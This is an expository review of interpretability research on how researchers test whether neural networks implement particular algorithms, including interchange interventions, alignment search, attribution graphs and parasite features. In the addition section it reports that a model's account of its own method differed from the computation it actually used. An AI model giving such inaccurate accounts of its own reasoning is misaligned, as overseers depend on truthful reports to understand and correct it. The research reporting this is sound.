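Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used interchange interventions on a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their proposed algorithm came from natural logic, which works on phrases instead of translating them into formulas. For example, "angry baker" is narrower than "baker", so "every baker sings" entails "every angry baker sings", but "some baker sings" does not entail "some angry baker sings". The algorithm works out how the smaller phrases are related and then how words such as "every" and "some" affect the relation between the whole sentences.

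The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on half a million sentence pairs built from templates. It answered 88.5% of a difficult test set correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM. To test whether BERT used the natural logic algorithm, they took one phrase at a time, such as the object of the sentence, and looked for a hidden state that represented the relation between the phrase's versions in the two sentences. At each candidate location, they swapped hidden states between all pairings of 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly, which made a million swaps per location.

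They did not expect every swap to work, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer in both directions. At least one swap in the group also had to change the answer. For almost every phrase, the group covered a significant number of examples in BERT and far fewer in the LSTM. The best location for the object phrase was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective that describes the object.

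BERT's training data included labels for the relations between the smaller phrases, and without those labels its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment shows that a network can use these relations when it is trained on them, but not that it would learn natural logic from the final answers alone. The experiment also tested one phrase at a time, so it doesn't show whether BERT ever carries out the whole algorithm on a single example.

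The comparison with probes is the most useful result for other work. Probes could read the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location that Geiger and colleagues tried, but swaps worked at only a few. They explain how this can happen with a tiny network that adds three numbers. It computes three hidden values from the inputs x, y and z:

h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x + y + z, h₃ = z

The output is h₂. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3. A probe would read x + y perfectly from h₁, which might suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. For the source input (4, 5, 6), h₁ is 9. If the proposed algorithm were correct, replacing h₁ in the base run with this 9 would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6 because nothing later in the network uses h₁.

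### Learning the alignment map

The 2021 test assumed that each variable occupied its own set of numbers in the hidden state. A network can instead spread two variables over the same numbers. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two hidden values are

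h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It answers true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, and this gives the correct answer for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stands for p. She takes the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If she is right, copying h₁ from the source into the base should make both inputs true, so the network should answer true. But the source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network answers false. She might conclude that the network has no separate representation of p.

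That would be a mistake. The two hidden values are just p and q in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

If she copies y₁ instead and then reverses the rotation, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network outputs true, as predicted.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one:

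1. Fix a candidate algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. Generate many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to calculate the correct answer after each swap.
3. Rotate the hidden states of the base and the source, starting with an arbitrary rotation.
4. Copy the assigned coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
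5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error. The network's own parameters never change.
6. After many rounds, fix the rotation and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in learning it.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to small networks that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. They balanced true and false answers, so chance was 50%. In the first layer, the algorithm that computes both L and R reached an IIA of 100% in the best setting. A search through groups of individual numbers reached only 60%. The algorithm that stores the first object stayed close to chance in every layer.

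These are the best results of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to learn the rotation. The researchers separately plotted the scores on 19,200 pairs they had set aside for testing, and those scores are better evidence.

In later layers, the score for L and R fell towards chance, as one would expect if the network had already combined the two values into an answer. This fits the proposed order of the steps.

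### Looking inside a variable

Even with a perfect score, it can be unclear what a hidden state represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The candidate algorithm determines whether the first word entails the second, and reverses the result if the sentence contains a negation. DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA, which seemed to show that part of a hidden state represented "taxi entails car".

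They then ran DAS again inside that part of the hidden state and split it almost perfectly into one piece for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The hidden state stored the two words separately, and later layers compared them. Swapping both words at once has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so the original test could not show which of the two the hidden state contained.

The same method failed on the hierarchical equality networks, where the first object could not be recovered from the part of the hidden state that stood for L. The score was 51%, about the same as guessing. Those networks had apparently computed whether the objects matched and dropped the objects from that part of the hidden state.

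A network might store "Rex is an A" and "every A is a B" next to each other without concluding that Rex is a B. If a researcher swapped both premises together, the answer would change exactly as it would if she had swapped a state representing "Rex is a B". To show that the network has drawn this conclusion, she would also have to show that she cannot split the state into the two premises.

The DAS experiments used untrained networks as a control. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small untrained networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high score may therefore partly reflect how much freedom the search had.

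### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret because the algorithm might describe the network well on most inputs or be misleading about all of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs.

They trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. The network might add X and Y first, or Y and Z, or X and Z, so they used DAS to look for each of these partial sums at every layer. Up to the fourth layer, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by the eleventh it had only the total. In between, none of the partial sums fitted perfectly, but X + Y fitted best. This makes sense because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use X while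 processing Y but doesn't yet have access to Z.

One candidate algorithm, whose only intermediate value is the total of all three numbers, did score 100% at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the total. IIA therefore needs to be interpreted together with how much of the computation the algorithm specifies.

A combined algorithm might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial algorithm otherwise. In practice, the researchers use the results of the swaps to assign inputs to algorithms. They set a minimum IIA, and for each candidate algorithm a program builds a large group of inputs on which the candidate reaches that minimum. The program assigns the largest group to its candidate, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to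 the trivial algorithm. The *strength* of the combined algorithm is the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms.

Their other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". One method is to work out the brackets first and then apply the outer "not". Another is to use De Morgan's laws to rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". When the researchers required an IIA of 100% in one of the later layers, no single candidate covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs, but one combination of candidates covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they required only 80%, single candidates covered all 64. Whether an algorithm fits can therefore depend on the chosen threshold.

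Combining algorithms is more accurate than using a single average, but it also makes a good fit easier to get. The program chooses the groups using the same swaps that determine their scores, and the threshold applies only to swaps within a group. If two equal groups covered 56 of the 64 inputs, the threshold would apply to 2 × 28² = 1,568 of the 4,096 possible swaps, or 38%. The result would be much more convincing if a simple property of the input, such as the size of X, predicted which algorithm the network would use on untested inputs.

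### Attribution graphs

All of these tests begin with a candidate algorithm. With an attribution graph, the researcher instead starts from what happens inside the network on a single prompt and looks for an algorithm there. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method uses features, as sparse autoencoders do, but trains them for a different job. The features learn to imitate the parts of the transformer that process information at each token's position, and together they form a *replacement model* for those parts. Only about a hundred features are active at any one position. To build a graph for a prompt, the researchers then do the following:

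1. Run the prompt through the original model and hold its attention pattern fixed, so that information moves between positions exactly as it did in that run.
2. Add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The weight of the arrow from feature s to feature t is A = a × w, where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection.
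4. Remove the features and arrows with little influence on the output, and group similar features under a single label.
5. Strengthen or suppress some of the features in the original model, and check that the effects agree with the graph.

After the corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence comes from changing features in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graphs in broad terms, with some deviations.

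### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas. Another leads from "capital" to features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The two paths meet at features that promote the word "Austin". A third path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features, so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

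Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step path by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the Texas step. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". The later part of the computation therefore seems to find the capital of whatever place the features represent, rather than relying only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin.

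This experiment is closely related to an interchange intervention, since the new features come from the model's own processing of another prompt. But an interchange intervention copies the value unchanged, whereas here the researchers also chose how strongly to activate the features. Features for places that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation. A few successful swaps on one sentence also aren't comparable to an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measured over thousands of pairs. The swaps show that the Texas features can determine the answer, but not how often the model relies on them for other questions of this kind.

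### Two ways to add

The addition case compares a graph with the model's own account of its method. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. The other works out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

The estimate and the last digit are enough to find the sum because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer, so the model doesn't need an exact sum or a carried digit.

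When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and learned to do addition separately, by predicting the results of sums.

The school method is a valid formal reconstruction of the model's answers, since it gives the right result for every sum. Interventions could distinguish it from the method in the graph, but only if the researcher changes the right variable. Suppose the base is 36 + 59 and the source is 32 + 51, whose sum ends in 3 and needs no carrying. Copying only the last digit from the source should give 93 under either method. Copying only the carried digit should change 95 to 85 if the model uses the school method. If the model has no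 state for the carried digit, no swap should reliably do this.

In this case, the model's explanation clearly differs from its computation. The model gave that explanation after answering, so the case doesn't show that a chain of thought written before an answer is equally unreliable. Few answers have a graph to compare with the text, so researchers more often test stated reasoning by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions it.

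### What the graphs leave out

No single figure measures how much of a model's computation an attribution graph explains, because the method loses information at several stages. Without corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which made the test harder. The corrections make the replacement match the original on any particular prompt, but the graph doesn't explain where the corrections come from.

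Removing the less important features typically makes a graph ten times smaller but reduces how much of the behaviour it explains by 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers simplify it further into a diagram with a few labelled boxes, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", using their own judgement about which features belong together.

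Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas and addition examples show that a model can work in these ways, but they are not a random sample of its reasoning.

The graphs also don't explain why attention moved information from one position to another, only what information it moved. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, an 18-layer model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers think the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the method takes as given.

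This could leave out the most important step in a problem like Rex's. To conclude that Rex is a B, a model has to connect "Rex is an A" with "every A is a B" rather than with "no D is a C". If attention determines which premise the model uses, the graph would show that the right premise reached the conclusion but not how the model selected it.

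## Why a high intervention score can mislead

The search for an alignment map can itself produce a good score. Geiger and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect when DAS scored above chance on untrained networks whose hidden layers were far larger than their inputs. DAS searches only over rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated. The map has to be reversible so that the researcher can translate the result of a swap back into a hidden state.

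*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible map, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided the network meets a few conditions. The test then can't show which of these algorithms the network uses. The theorem covers interchange interventions.

### The theorem and its proof

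The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts are countable because each one is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some hidden state would lead the rest of the network to give that answer.
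4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own coordinate, in an order that matches the algorithm's steps, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. For example, they prove that a transformer with random parameters almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct if it calculates with unlimited precision.

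The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, whether Rex is a B. The map can number all the hidden states that real inputs produce at the chosen layer, then turn state 17 into the list (17, 17, …, 17), state 42 into (42, 42, …, 42), and so on. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so anyone who knows the algorithm can work out from any one coordinate whether Rex is a B.

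If state 17 is the base and state 42 is the source, copying the first coordinate gives (42, 17, …, 17), a mixed list that no real input produces. The map can therefore translate it back into any hidden state not already in use. The list identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to calculate the algorithm's answer after the swap. If that answer is "no", the map translates the list into a hidden state that makes the network output "no".

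Such a hidden state exists by assumption, and very small changes to it leave the answer the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from. The mixed lists are countable, so each can have its own hidden state. The network then gives the algorithm's answer after every swap, and the IIA is 100%.

The perfect score here comes from the map, because to build it someone would have to run the algorithm on every combination of base and source and write the answers into the map. This is a more elaborate version of Putnam's trick of labelling the rock's states after the event. With such a map, a network that answered the original problems correctly would score perfectly as a stepwise deriver even if it had settled on "yes" early or had only completed a familiar pattern.

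### Maps that researchers can train

Proving that a map exists doesn't guarantee that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They returned to the hierarchical equality task, with its two pairs of objects, and compared rotations with much more flexible maps made from reversible neural networks.

When the map was limited to rotations, the algorithm that first checks each pair fitted much less well in the third layer than in the first two, as in the original DAS experiments. It fitted almost perfectly in all three layers when the map was flexible, so the apparent discovery about where the network stores its comparisons depended on the choice of map.

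The most flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% on untrained networks in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% by chance. An untrained network has not learned to compare anything, so the map must have supplied most of the comparison.

Sutter and colleagues then tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Of the sizes they tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible maps gave perfect or nearly perfect scores on untrained models of every size.

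Sutter and colleagues also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. The algorithm fit these models worse than it fit the same models before training. They suggest that the hidden states of small models become harder for the map to use late in training.

A network can fail a task and still score well on swaps. If the base and the source are the same input, copying changes nothing and the network gives its usual wrong answer. But if the inputs differ, the swap creates a new hidden state, and a suitable map can make that state produce the right answer. A score above the network's own accuracy is therefore a warning sign. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw this even with rotations, and they suggest that the map itself may have learned the task.

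### Existence and generalisation

One algorithm for the equality task stores the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. Its IIA stayed near 50% with individual hidden values, rotations and flexible maps alike. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they hadn't found one. When they trained a flexible map on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those same swaps, apparently by memorising them. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it scored no more than 55% on its training swaps, apparently because there were too many to memorise.

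The network still encoded the first object's identity, but in differences too small for the map to use. In ten samples of 1.28 million inputs, no two inputs produced the same hidden state, though some hidden states were very close together. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on which pairs matched were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that disagreed were about 0.015 apart, some 45 times as far. In the original inputs, the second distance was only about twice the first.

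This failure supports the use of interventions, because it shows that a map researchers can train will not fit just any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

However, their trained maps also worked on held-out test inputs, so an ordinary held-out test is too easy. A harder test uses new inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs. When the test sentences contained none of the names in the training sentences, the score was low. The algorithm's variable records only which person is the giver, so a map that had found this variable should have worked for any two names.

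Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard also make generalisation central to their defence of causal abstraction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They use causal abstraction to explain what it means for a system to implement a computation, and argue that such questions are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof does badly by that standard, because it doesn't cover a new input until someone has run the algorithm on that input and added the results. But under this defence, a high IIA on familiar inputs is only part of the evidence researchers have to report.

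### How simple the map should be

Another response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues tested maps on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at different stages of training. The model began to learn the task with the names at around step 3,000. A flexible eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. The score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, because it supports the score for rotations and shows that the eight-layer map's score is not evidence of the model's own structure.

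Restricting the map to rotations assumes that networks store variables along straight directions in their hidden states, but there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. A rotation can miss a variable that the network stores in some other way, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. A more flexible map might find the variable, but it might also find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

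A flexible map can create a variable that the network has not computed. In the version of the Rex problem with two possible letters, A and D, Rex is a B only if his letter matches the one in the rule. Suppose the hidden state at some layer stores Rex's letter as *a* and the rule's letter as *r*, with 1 for A and −1 for D, but the network has not yet compared them. Rex is a B when *a* × *r* is 1, so the map can create this variable by multiplying the two stored values.

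A flexible map can replace the pair (*a*, *r*) with (*a* × *r*, *r*). This is reversible, because multiplying the first number by *r* again gives back *a*. Rex is a B in a base with *a* = 1 and *r* = 1, but not in a source with *a* = −1 and *r* = 1. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (−1, 1), which translates back to *a* = −1 and *r* = 1. The later layers compare the letters, which now differ, and output that Rex is not a B, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so the IIA is 100%. The researcher would conclude that this layer represents "Rex is a B", although the multiplication happened only in her map.

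Researchers who use probes have had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be. Some, like Hewitt and Liang, subtract the probe's score on a control task. Others report how accuracy changes with the probe's complexity, or penalise probes with longer descriptions. Researchers have not generally accepted any of these solutions. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the names experiment, because the scores from those maps followed the model's performance, but they admit that they can't formalise this intuition. They recommend deciding case by case.

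### Illusions with simple maps

Even a rotation can find a variable where the network does not use one. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). A network with three hidden values is enough to show the problem:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which the network gets from h₃. Nothing uses h₁. A nonzero h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero.

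Suppose a researcher proposes that x is stored along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. She takes a base with x = 1, where the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and a source with x = 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Copying the source's position along that direction adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if she had replaced x. The same swap works for any two inputs. But h₃, the value the network normally uses, has not changed. The swap used information from h₁, which has no effect on the output, to change h₂, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

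*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), by Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others, argues that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it changes something that later layers ignore. The small network, for example, represents x in both h₁ and h₃, so the natural direction for x lies halfway between them. Copying along that direction changes h₁, which has no effect on the output. The swap is still legitimate, because it turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5), the hidden state that the network really has when x is 5.

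That is a good reply to anyone who rejects every intervention with an inactive part. But it does not justify intervening along the direction between h₁ and h₂, because h₂ is always zero in this network unless someone intervenes. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on what one means by a cause.

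### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem, in which an alignment map connects two things that the network keeps separate. The paper's thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are", and in which the subject's gender makes no difference to the verb. The experiment then adds a neuron to one layer that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

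Now suppose a researcher proposes the absurd rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". In this example, the reading along the model's number direction, which controls the verb, is −0.5 for a singular subject, and a positive reading produces "are". The researcher's map uses the direction halfway between this one and the inert neuron. The readings on the inert neuron and the number direction are (−1, −0.5) for the base, "The man next to the counter", and (1, −0.5) for the source, "The woman next to the counter". Copying the source's position along the halfway direction adds 1 to each of the base's readings, which gives (0, 0.5). The number reading is now positive, so the model continues with "are".

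The alignment map read the gender from a neuron that has no effect on the output and wrote the result to the direction that controls the verb, so the swap made it look as though gender controls the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the neuron a discriminative direction, because it separates inputs by some property, and the direction that controls the verb a steering direction, because moving along it changes the output predictably. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map creates by linking two such directions that the network itself doesn't link.

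Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case of a parasite feature. A parasite feature's discriminative direction need not be inert, since the model may use it for something else, and its steering direction may be active in ordinary text. A swap can then leave the network in a state that it also reaches naturally from different inputs, so checking for unusual hidden states may not detect the parasite feature.

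A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. Other invertible linear maps can read along one direction, write along another and amplify the signal, so parasite features are easier to find with them. Suppose the values along a discriminative direction are between 4 and 5 for one group of inputs and between −5 and −4 for another. The values along the steering direction are normally between 2 and 3 or between −3 and −2, and the output depends reliably on the sign once the value is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

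A linear map can add half of any difference in the discriminative readings to the steering reading. A swap between the groups then moves the steering reading by at least 4, from −3 to 1 or beyond, which changes the output. A swap within a group moves it by at most 0.5, so the output stays the same. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within them. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

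### Agreement and addition

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies any invertible linear map to just two of its coordinates. They trained these maps to make the gender of the subject control the number of the verb in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The swaps had strong effects across the model's layers, while those using only rotations had weaker and less consistent effects.

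This result wouldn't fool any researcher, because the model follows the rule only when someone intervenes. Otherwise, it continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". The other task, two-digit addition, is more worrying. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of these problems correctly, so one could reasonably guess that it carries the one.

For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry, and 18 + 11 does not. If a researcher copies the carry variable from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had used rotations to look for a carry variable in Llama and had not found one. Using the slightly more flexible maps, Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced the predicted changes with high accuracy. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that Llama adds the way children learn to at school.

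They then examined the plane formed by the two coordinates that the map used. They moved a prompt's hidden state around this plane and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving the hidden state along the other diagonal, perpendicular to the first, raised or lowered the answer by 10. The map for gender and verbs had the same arrangement. But when they trained a map on ordinary number agreement, which the model does perform, the hidden states for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb, and the two directions were not perpendicular.

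Removing two random coordinates from Llama's hidden state left its accuracy on addition at about 99.1% on average, the same as before. Removing both of the coordinates in question lowered it only to 98.8%. If the model relied on them to carry the one, accuracy should have fallen much more. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so they treat this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on them.

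Researchers could also use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10. This is a particularly useful control because no method of addition carries a one and then adds, say, 7. If a map can link the carry signal to an arbitrary change in the answer, its success with 10 is weak evidence of how the model adds.

The definition is the weakest part of the argument. A feature is parasitic only if the network does not connect the two directions, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly what this means. We can decide the question from English grammar for gender and verb number, but not for addition, where a carry really should raise the answer by 10. The right angle between the directions is not enough by itself either, because a later layer could read one direction and write to the other. The removal test is therefore important evidence for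 addition. Even if this carry variable is parasitic, the model may represent a genuine one in a way that their maps could not find.

### Many perfect explanations

A high intervention score can also mislead when many explanations fit perfectly and there is no agreed way to choose among them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

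There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round. Méloux and colleagues found 56 formulas for XOR that use only "and", "or" and "not", up to three levels deep.

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of the network in two ways. The first, which some researchers use, is to find a circuit, a part of the network that can perform the task alone, and then interpret it. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' values. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

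Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network, as in DAS. Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms for XOR against every group of neurons. They found mappings with an IIA of 100% for both algorithms, 159 in total when nested mappings are not counted separately.

A single neuron can show where some of this ambiguity comes from. Suppose its value is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. If the analyst counts 1 and 2 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If she counts only 2 as "true", it computes "and". Both readings match its values on all four combinations of inputs.

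These totals exaggerate the number of real conflicts. Chalmers accepted that a system can implement several computations at once, and a network with spare neurons might well contain the same algorithm in two places. Méloux and colleagues count the two copies as incompatible explanations, but both could be true. "Or" and "and" are also both accurate, if incomplete, descriptions of the neuron that adds its inputs. Even so, the tests cannot show which description matters for the output, and two rival explanations are enough for identifiability to fail.

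The problem worsened as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true circuit totals are higher, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

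In a network with three neurons in each hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates learned at once rose to four, and didn't change significantly after that. Language models learn far more tasks, which may reduce the ambiguity, but they are also far larger. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

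In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that simplicity should decide between explanations, and ask why one extra neuron would be a reason to dismiss a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

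### Whether prediction and control are enough

Perhaps an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control what the network does. They say Wu and colleagues used this argument to defend DAS, since a direction it finds can help with both even if the network normally computes its output differently. Physicists already accept something similar in classical mechanics. They routinely use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions, which describe the same motion in terms of different quantities.

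The comparison with physics is limited because those two theories predict the same result for every experiment, while an alignment map may agree with the network only on the kinds of swap used to find it. A researcher can use the parasitic map for verbs to control the model's output, turning "is" into "are". But her explanation wrongly predicts that the model will write "the woman are" without any intervention. In the addition task, the carry explanation predicts that removing the carry variable will ruin the model's sums, but removing it barely affects them.

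Even on the pragmatic view, therefore, a high IIA is not always enough. Someone who only wants to change a model's output can use a parasitic map, but an auditor needs an explanation that also correctly predicts what the unmodified model will do on new problems. A high IIA on the old problems does not guarantee that.

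## Networks whose procedure is known in advance

Researchers can test whether a method recovers a network's real structure by trying it on a network whose structure they already know. They don't know a language model's structure in advance, because nobody wrote its procedure. Shai and colleagues designed the process that generated their transformers' training data, but even they did not know in advance how the transformers would learn to predict that data.

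### Compiled transformers and planted circuits

Researchers can get such a network by writing its procedure as a program. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the parameters of a transformer. One such program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled transformer, one part marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and attention then averages the marks up to each position. For the text "a x x a", the results are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Because researchers know this procedure, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

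Compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most parameters in a compiled transformer are zero, that no two variables are stored in the same numbers, and that only a small part of each hidden state is used. A method might therefore succeed on a compiled transformer and fail on a trained one.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained transformers to follow the same steps as the compiled programs. They chose in advance which component of the transformer would stand for each variable. During training, they penalised the transformer whenever swapping values in one of these components did not have the effect the program predicted.

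This is not enough by itself, because the rest of the network can interfere. Suppose the program calculates 3x + 2, and the network adds up three hidden values:

h₁ = 3x, h₂ = x, h₃ = 2 − x

The researcher has assigned 3x to h₁. If she copies h₁ from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1, the output is 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, which matches the program, as does the output of every other swap of h₁. But copying h₂ changes the output from 5 to 9, although h₂ corresponds to nothing in the program. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swapped an unassigned component. Their finished networks passed both tests on every swap in the validation data.

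The planted answer therefore depends on interchange interventions. These can mislead a researcher who searches for an alignment map, but Gupta and colleagues largely avoided this problem by fixing the map before training and building it from whole components.

Their collection has 86 networks, and they tried five circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. A method that removes connections one at a time clearly beat one that learns which components to keep. In an earlier comparison without planted circuits, it was much less clear which of those two was better. A fast approximation performed poorly, but a refined version of it was a strong contender for the best method.

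These networks resemble trained ones more closely than compiled transformers do, both in the spread of their parameters and in how they respond when researchers disable parts of them. But they are tiny, and each performs a single task. One of the larger ones has six layers and hidden states of 64 numbers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks have too few features to crowd many variables into the same numbers, as researchers expect language models to do. A method may therefore work on these networks and still fail on larger ones, but one that fails on these probably doesn't deserve trust on larger ones either.

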